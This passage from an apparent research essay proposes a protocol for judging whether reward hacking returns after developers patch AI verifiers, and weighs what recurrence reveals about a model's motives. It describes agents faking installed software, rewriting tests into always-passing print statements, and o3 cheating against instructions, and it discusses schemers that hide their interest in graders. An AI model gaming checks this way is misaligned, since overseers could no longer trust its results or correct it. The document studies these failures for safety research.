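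The third condition needs a change before it can be used to judge fixes. If developers retrain a model to stop it cheating, someone could argue that the retrained model is no longer the same system. By that argument, no failure could return after a fix to a model. A rule for recurrence therefore has to state that a system still counts as the same one after the fix.

### Step 1: Write the rules, with borderline cases

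There seems to be no standard protocol for testing recurrence claims, but researchers could build one from existing methods. The maintainers of task 1219 would first write rules at three levels and decide some difficult cases in advance.

| Level | What counts | A borderline case and its ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | The agent replaces the program that reports screen sizes | The agent leaves the program alone but makes the system run a substitute: counts |
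| Family | The agent fakes evidence that the display software is installed or running | The agent sets up two screen sizes properly and fakes the third: counts |
| Reward hacking | The agent passes by a method meant to satisfy the verifier without doing the task | The agent makes an honest mistake that the verifier misses: doesn't count |

The words "or running" settle the earlier disagreement about the fake process, which now belongs to the family.

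*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows why rulings on borderline cases are worth writing down. The study examined whether language models invent citations because training rewards answers that look well sourced. Its rules treat a real work cited with the wrong year as an ordinary error, but a real title paired with another real work's authors as a fabrication, because no such work exists. Without that ruling, judges applying the definition "a citation to a work that doesn't exist" would have had to decide each mismatch for themselves.

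The rules also have to specify whether failed attempts count. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, 8.36% of late responses passed only by cheating, but 15.08% contained the cheating method. The second figure is higher because a correct program can also include a rigged test. Under the thresholds they used for their predictions, 8.36% is undecided and 15.08% counts as persistent cheating.

A rule such as "fakes evidence that the software is installed or running" covers methods the maintainers have never seen, so they don't need to list exploits that agents haven't invented yet. They do need a procedure for unclear cases. Naboulsi planned a second analysis that treated every unverifiable citation as a fabrication. The maintainers could similarly count none of the unclear events as returns, then count all of them, and call the result undecided if the verdict changes.

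This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a new exploit may fit a rule's wording but not its purpose, or the reverse. If most events are unclear, the category has failed, and the maintainers need to write a better one and test it on new runs.

### Step 2: Measure the baseline rate

Next, the maintainers count events at all three levels in runs on the unpatched task. They need to exclude honest solutions, which can be hard to identify. Rajan asked a model to write wrong programs that would pass a task's tests. When the model couldn't see the correct fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix. Counting those as cheating would inflate the baseline and could hide a later rise.

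These runs are a pilot, so the maintainers may use them to improve the rules. They should then report how many pilot runs they did and what they changed, as Vaccaro recommends, and exclude the pilot events from the final count.

### Step 3: Fix the time window and the search effort

The verdict on a fix can depend on when the test ends. In one run by Li and colleagues, a heavy penalty reduced cheating to 2.0% of responses around training steps 16 to 20. Someone who stopped at step 20 would have thought that the penalty had nearly worked, but the rate climbed to 10.2% by steps 36 to 40, and to 44.9% within ten steps after the researchers resumed training.

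The maintainers register the number of runs in advance and stop when they reach it, so that no critic can keep adding runs until enough events in the family turn up.

They also register what affects how hard the agents will look for exploits, including the model, the number of attempts per task, the instructions and whether agents can read the verifier. Earlier experiments showed that each of these can change the rate. Vaccaro recommends recording a model's exact version and the date of access, because companies sometimes change a model without renaming it.

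### Step 4: Set the threshold

In the earlier 500-run example, the family should produce one event without substitution and 11 if half of the blocked attempts move to sibling exploits. The maintainers have to choose how many events will lead them to declare substitution. If they choose five, the chance of a false alarm is:

1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.004

The terms in brackets cover zero to four events. The chance of detecting the substitution comes from the same formula with an expected count of 11:

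1 − e^(−11) × (1 + 11 + 11²/2 + 11³/6 + 11⁴/24) ≈ 0.985

| Declare substitution at | False alarms when there is none | Detection when half of the attempts move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 event or more | 63% | 99.998% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 99.9% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 98.5% |
| 7 or more | 0.008% | 92% |

The first row is the rule people apply when they say "it happened again". Raising the threshold from one event to five removes nearly all false alarms and reduces detection very little.

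A broad category makes the trade-off worse. For all reward hacking, the expected count is six events without the substitution and 16 with it. To keep false alarms at about 0.4%, the maintainers would have to wait for 14 events before raising an alarm, and they would then detect the substitution only 73% of the time.

The threshold of five is reliable only if the baseline is accurate. If the family's true rate is four events per 500 runs instead of one, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.4% to 37%. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent.

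A threshold of five would usually miss weaker substitution. If only a tenth of the blocked attempts move, the family would produce three events on average, and the chance of reaching five is 18%. A count below five therefore doesn't rule out substitution. With 2,500 runs and a threshold of ten, the maintainers would detect this weaker effect 93% of the time, with false alarms in about 3% of cases. They should choose the number of runs based on how much substitution would matter to them.

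### Step 5: Keep some known exploits back

A held-out exploit set is a collection of known exploits that developers set aside while making a fix and then use to test it. It shows whether the patch covers more than the examples its makers saw. The exploits should come from varied sources. Zhong and colleagues took theirs from other teams' reports of exploits found by people and by several companies' models, so that they weren't testing only against the attack style of the model that had helped build the patches.

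The set can be used for only one confirmatory test. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for generating personalised content, rules out tuning a later version on formal test data that have been revealed and then presenting those data again as independent evidence. Exploits that a fixer has seen should likewise not be reused as independent evidence for a later fix.

Like the earlier attacks on patched verifiers, this test finds gaps in the patch and doesn't measure switching.

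### Step 6: Run a comparison

To measure switching, the maintainers need agents that nobody has told to cheat, working on patched and unpatched versions of the task during the same period. The agents on the unpatched version show how many new cheats would have appeared without the patch, like the comparison group in Peterson and colleagues' trial of therapy for tics.

Li and colleagues' results show how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. At the start of one experiment, 24% of a model's responses were cheats. Cheating rose to 53% without audits, and to between 36% and 52% in three runs in which the stronger verifier audited randomly chosen groups of responses. The audits therefore did little harm and perhaps a little good, but comparing the audited runs only with the starting rate would suggest that they had backfired.

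If the agents are still learning, the unpatched version will train some of them to cheat. To avoid that, developers could instead compare two patches, one that blocks only the fake binary and one that blocks the whole family. More unrelated exploits under the second patch would suggest that agents had switched to exploits outside the family. This comparison would not show how many agents switched after the first patch, because neither group could use the original exploit.

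### Step 7: Classify the events blind

Judges should classify each event without knowing whether it came from the patched group. Otherwise, a judge who expects the patch to fail may be more likely to mistake a new exploit for the old one. Hiding the group takes some work, because error messages from the new check may appear in the patched group's logs.

At least two judges should classify the same events independently. Rajan had a model review 169 programs that had passed their tests but gave a different answer from the correct fix on an input described in the task, and decide whether each was wrong or harmlessly different. A second model, which couldn't see the first one's verdicts, agreed with it on 79% of them, a kappa of only 0.58. Both models called 56 programs wrong (6.4% of the 873 in the audit), and at least one called 92 wrong (10.5%).

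Rajan reports both figures, which is better than choosing one. But all the reviewers were models, and they may share blind spots. People also disagree, as they did on 17 of 100 pairs in the check on the SocioHack judge. Naboulsi checked the judge model against one person's labels, and so has no measure of agreement between people.

The maintainers should use a program wherever one can settle the question. In a separate trial, a judge model was wrong on 16 of the 42 verdicts that Rajan could check by running the tests. On task 1219, a program could check whether the display works at all three sizes, so the judges would only have to decide which family an exploit belongs to.

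### Step 8: Publish the results at every level

The chosen level may turn out to be wrong. If the maintainers publish counts for the exploit, its family and all reward hacking, readers with a different purpose can use the count that suits them. Vaccaro applies the same principle to robustness checks, requiring researchers to list every version they plan to test and then report every result.

But checking several levels also gives several chances of a positive result. An early draft of Naboulsi's plan would have accepted a positive result from either of two tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the combined rate could have reached 9.75%. The final plan required both tests to succeed. They didn't, and Naboulsi reported that the prediction had failed. The maintainers could likewise require a positive result at every level, or choose one level in advance to decide the verdict.

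If researchers later find a better category, they can report it as exploratory beside the original. Naboulsi had to do something similar because a registered rule accepted any citation that a database lookup had confirmed, and some of these confirmations were wrong. Under the original rule, asking fine-tuned models for citations raised the share of answers with fabrications by 25.5 percentage points. Under the corrected rule, the rise was 39.5 points. The paper reports both results, so readers can see that the correction changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

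The maintainers should publish their results even if the failure doesn't return. Otherwise, people may hear only about the patches that failed. The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a journal that would accept negative results and could promise, before an experiment starts, to publish the outcome.

### Who chooses the category, and who gets to see it

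A developer can follow all eight steps and still choose an easy category, such as one exact exploit, and a critic can still choose a very broad one. It would help if both sides wrote the rules together, especially if each contributed the borderline cases it cares about most. If they can't agree, they can register two categories and state their predictions for each.

*PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, includes a stage for this kind of criticism. Evaluators circulate a plan for review, register it, and explain any later departures from it. They may register it publicly or share it only with selected reviewers. Outside review also makes it harder to register an experiment that has already been run, because a reviewer may ask for changes to the plan. However, a developer can still choose reviewers who are not demanding.

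Publishing the category creates a different risk, that developers will train against it. If training removes the whole family of exploits, the fix has worked. But a model may instead learn to avoid only the published examples, or to cheat in ways that the judges' rules don't cover. The count of recurrences then falls while the cheating continues. Li and colleagues warn that training against even a strong verifier would push a model towards any blind spots the verifier has. Developers should therefore not train on the verdicts of the judges who count recurrences.

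Researchers can also commit to a plan before making it public. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a series of studies of the software around a language model, registered its fourth study with a time stamp and an embargo. It also recorded a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, but once the plan is published, anyone can check that the two match.

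If the category is sealed until the results come out, people can't object to it beforehand. Showing the plan to a few critics in confidence is a reasonable compromise, but everyone else has to trust those critics until then. Sealing also works only once, because developers can train against the category and its exploits after publication. A team that patches its verifiers every month would therefore need a steady supply of new held-out exploits from people outside the team.

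## What would a well-counted recurrence show about its cause?

Suppose the maintainers of task 1219 define their category in advance, expect one sibling exploit in 500 runs and count eleven. Bad luck is a poor explanation for that result. The agents may have met the patch and looked for a way round it, as the nearest unblocked strategy argument predicts, but several more ordinary explanations could account for the same eleven events.

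| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Incomplete fix: the patch missed some forms of the old exploit | The leftover forms pass both the old verifier and the new one, and are no more common than before |
| Fix undone: a later change weakened the patch | Old cheats fail at first, then pass again after a particular update |
| Unmasking: the blocked exploit hid others that agents were already prepared to use | The rise appears at full size in the first runs after the patch, before anything could have been learned |
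| A more capable model, or harder tasks | The siblings become more common on the unpatched task too |
| More searching by testers | The same extra effort turns up more cheats in runs from before the patch |
| Optimization moving to the next-best option | Cheating shifts towards whatever still passes, and keeps shifting as agents learn |

More than one of these can be true at once. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalising detected hacks left high rates of hacks that the detector couldn't catch. Models trained without any penalty learned both kinds, so the penalty may have pushed models towards the undetected hacks or may have had no effect on them.

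### Returns without any new behaviour

Replaying saved cheats after every update catches an undone fix in a verifier, as it does in other software. It can also show that a return involved no new behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues rescored their fixed set of unguided KernelBench attacks against the loosened verifiers, 2% passed after the second round, 61% after the fifth and none after the eighth. Only the verifier had changed, though the rates alone could suggest that the attackers had found a way round the patches by round five. Attacks from a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded only 2% of the time against the same fifth-round verifier, so the apparent return also depended on whose attacks the researchers replayed.

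One repair in the same project was later undone. By round eleven, a fixer had found that its defences were rejecting a standard way of submitting code, and had narrowed them so that 94% of one model's honest submissions passed. In later rounds, the broader defences were imported again from other tasks, and by the end no honest submission passed. Stone's list of zero-days also includes both undone and incomplete fixes.

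Testing new cheats on the original verifier shows which ones were available all along, like the second attack on plexus-utils, and which use a loophole the patch created, as in Eurisko's wargame.

Changing the model can also raise the count, as it did for Rajan. On Thaman's benchmark, R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with further reinforcement learning, used exploits in 13.9% of runs, more than twenty times as often as DeepSeek-V3. *EvalSafetyGap* treats this comparison as only suggestive evidence about the effects of such training because it covers one model family.

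Testers can also raise the count by searching more thoroughly. METR first looked for cheating in one set of o3's runs by inspecting unusually high scores. It then read every run in the three task families where it had found cheating this way, and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores. Maintainers who only start reading logs closely after patching an exploit will see a similar increase.

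### How one exploit can hide another

Unmasking is easy to mistake for substitution. Suppose that in 20 of 500 runs before the patch, the agent uses the fake binary. In 10 of those 20, it also installs fake packages as a precaution. In one other run, the agent uses fake packages alone. The judges record only one exploit per run and give the fake binary precedence, so they count 20 runs with the fake binary and one with fake packages.

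The maintainers block the fake binary, and the agents behave exactly as before. The 10 runs that relied only on the fake binary now fail. The 10 that used both cheats still pass, and the judges now record them as fake packages, along with the one run already recorded that way. The sibling count of fake packages therefore rises from 1 to 11, although agents installed fake packages in 11 runs both before and after the block, and successful cheating fell from 21 runs to 11.

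Recording every exploit in a run would solve that problem, unless agents stop at the first exploit that works. In that case, the logs don't show what they would have tried next. The table shows three possibilities that look the same before the patch.

| Runs that use the fake binary | Fake binaries before | Siblings before | Siblings expected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are no more prone to sibling exploits than other runs | 20 | 1 | 1.04 |
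| Would use a sibling half the time if the fake binary failed | 20 | 1 | 11 |
| Would always use a sibling if the fake binary failed | 20 | 1 | 21 |

In the first row, the fake binary hides siblings only in the 4% of runs that use it, so the true sibling rate is 0.2% divided by 0.96, or about 0.21%. Large-scale unmasking requires the same runs to be prone to both exploits.

Medical statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. A patient who dies of one disease can't go on to die of another, so it's hard to tell how many patients would die of the second disease if doctors cured the first. Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975 that this number can't be calculated from the observed deaths unless the causes are independent, and the same data can't directly verify that they are. Assuming independence anyway can give results with "no resemblance to reality".

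*Understanding competing risks* notes another complaint, that the time at which a patient would have died of the other disease is somewhat hypothetical because no one can observe it. Developers have an advantage here, because they can block the fake binary, run the same model again and see what it does.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

The maintainers can separate the most explanations by running patched and unpatched tasks side by side with a frozen model (one whose training has stopped) and the same testers and instructions. A rise on both versions points to the tasks, the model or the testers. A rise on the patched version alone points to the patch, which may have unmasked an option the agent already had or prompted it to search for a new one when it hit the block. The logs can help distinguish these two possibilities. An agent that sees the fake binary fail and immediately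 installs fake packages probably had that option ready, while one that experiments for an hour is searching. Many runs will fall in between.

Freezing the model matters because it removes the training process, which can adapt when the world changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't. Language models fit this distinction less neatly because they can adapt without retraining, as Roth and colleagues' Wordle players did. The maintainers should therefore wipe the model's memory between runs, or at least test it both with and without the wipe.

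To find out what training contributes, developers could compare three copies of the model on the patched task: one frozen, one that continues training, and one trained from the beginning with the fake binary blocked. If the frozen copy produces eleven sibling events, the model already had the tendency. If the frozen copy produces one and the copy that continues training rises to eleven, training has shifted the cheating from the fake binary to its siblings. If the copy that never had access to the fake binary rises just as fast, the sibling events would have become more common anyway, and past success with the fake binary contributed little.

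*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* uses nearly this design. In the copies of the model that could still exploit one weakness, the ability to explain that weakness rose 12 to 17 training steps before exploitation did. This delay looks more like learning than unmasking, because unmasked behavior should appear at once.

The researchers trained another copy of the model for 80 steps with a correct reward, which cut cheating from 40% of attempts to 3%. When they restored the original flawed tests, cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with about 164 steps the first time. Throughout the training with the correct reward, the model could still explain the loopholes almost as well as before when asked, but anyone who tested only its behaviour would have concluded that the problem was gone. Cheating returned so quickly because the model was reusing something it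 had already learned.

Developers also need to train a copy of the model without any patch, because cheating can stop and return by itself. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests, but didn't suggest it. For about ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included checks that their own code couldn't pass. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always passed.

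The pattern appeared in all five repetitions for both models. If developers had patched something at step 10, they would have seen cheating stop and then return in a new form, and could easily have attributed both changes to the patch. The actual cause seems to have been how little reward the models could earn honestly. With easier problems, one model never went back to cheating, though the other did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, both models returned to cheating sooner.

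### Organisms that played dead

Even if these comparisons rule out everything except optimization, they don't show what is doing the optimizing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve computer programs by copying and mutating them and letting the most successful multiply. In one story, Charles Ofria describes a failure that came back after a fix.

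Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, which Ofria described as playing dead in front of a predator. They therefore seemed harmless in the test but replicated quickly everywhere else.

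Ofria's first fix was to give the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms could replicate faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only at random. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards. The fix that finally worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent instead of relying on a separate test. During the run, the system deleted any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

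The first fix succeeded if the failure is defined as "recognising the test inputs", but not if it is defined as "replicating faster without failing the test", which was what Ofria cared about. Selection favoured any organism that could get through the test, so the new exploit wasn't an accident. But the optimization was in the selection process, not in the organisms, which were very simple programs with no idea that there was a test and no plan to deceive anyone.

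Other stories in the collection follow the same course. When physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon, it produced one with every atom at the same point in space. They patched their model to forbid this, and the next results broke a different physical law. The physicists then gave up. Repeated patching can succeed, though. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs to faulty software, produced a sorting program that always returned an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. Lehman and colleagues report that better tests and bans on certain behaviours eventually led to working repairs.

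### The case for misaligned optimization

Unlike Ofria's organisms, an AI model can often tell what its users want. METR asked o3 ten times whether a cheating plan it had just produced followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It also cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the task was presented as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, though METR thinks the model could probably tell that the scenario was contrived.

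Awareness of this kind can grow during training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* tracked how a model reasoned about a fixed set of cheating solutions. At step 40, the model defended 82% of them as correct. By step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. Checkpoints that were better at explaining the loopholes also gave more misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if the model had learned something broader than a few tricks.

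There is also a theoretical reason to expect a broader cause. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that when a reward is flawed, the motives developers intended do not earn the most reward. It adds that narrow habits fail in unfamiliar environments, so varied training should strengthen motives that work in many settings, such as wanting reward. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, during capabilities training, increasingly favoured hints about what would be rewarded over direct instructions.

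Suppose a frozen model keeps finding new exploits after developers block the old ones, on tasks unlike any it trained on, even though it knows that nobody wants it to cheat. This recurrence would be evidence that the model has a general motive to pass, because a model with that motive would keep looking for exploits, while one that had only memorised tricks would probably run out.

### The case for mere search against a flawed measure

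A sceptic can reply that most recorded recurrences are nothing like that, because they happen during training. Training selects behaviour much as evolution does, so it can produce a new exploit whatever the model's goals. *Physics of RL* points out that a model can learn high-reward actions without representing reward. In the extreme case, it memorises a table of good actions for each training environment.

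*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the difficulty more precise by comparing three kinds of model:

- A reward-seeker cheats because it wants reward.
- A schemer cheats because high reward helps it survive training and gain power later.
- A "kludge" cheats out of a collection of narrower motives, such as making tests pass and pleasing the user.

All three would cheat in training whenever cheating was rewarded. A new exploit after a patch is therefore about equally likely with each of them, so it is little evidence for any one over the others.

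Some failures may not involve a motive to cheat. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that in simple grid games, leading models with no training on the tasks score well on the visible reward but badly on a hidden safety objective. A model that misses an objective it wasn't shown hasn't necessarily ignored anyone's wishes. The paper notes that seemingly safe behaviour can also come from misunderstanding the task.

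Wu and Tang searched their two models for internal signals of taking shortcuts, deceiving, and being evaluated. The shortcut signal tracked cheating more closely and consistently than the other two, and Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunism. Both models were small and had permission to edit their own tests, so the result may not extend to o3. But it fits with how readily cheating fell when the reward was correct, and with Khalifa and colleagues' model, which almost stopped cheating once its instructions no longer described the loophole.

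The sceptic seems right about recurrence during training. It shows that the measure still has a gap and that something is searching for it, but it reveals little about the model's goals. The other side's best evidence is mostly not about recurrence. O3's admissions and its disregard for instructions would be just as worrying if nobody had ever patched anything. Recurrence adds evidence about the model's goals mainly when a frozen model finds unfamiliar exploits on unfamiliar tasks, and few of the patching experiments tested that without telling the model to cheat.

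Ignoring a clear instruction is misaligned behaviour whatever the cause, but the cause affects what to expect next. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that a much more capable reward-seeker would look for creative ways to get reward, possibly including taking control from people. It says a model with a kludge of motives fitted to its training tasks would be unlikely to pursue such new strategies competently.

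Developers can test for reward-seeking more directly than by counting exploits. OpenAI defines it on its alignment blog as the degree to which a model's beliefs about what the grader prefers causally affect its behaviour. In one test, a model has to produce a random odd number, and a block of data that seems to be there by accident reveals a grader's preferences. Researchers can vary the apparent preference and see whether the answer follows it. OpenAI considers this better than reading the model's reasoning, because a model can act on such beliefs without mentioning them.

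A schemer could still pass by hiding its interest in the grader. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a test in which developers credibly offer high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour. A pure reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the tendency away. A model that cared more about keeping its influence after training would refuse, but a well-behaved model would too, so a refusal would not distinguish them.
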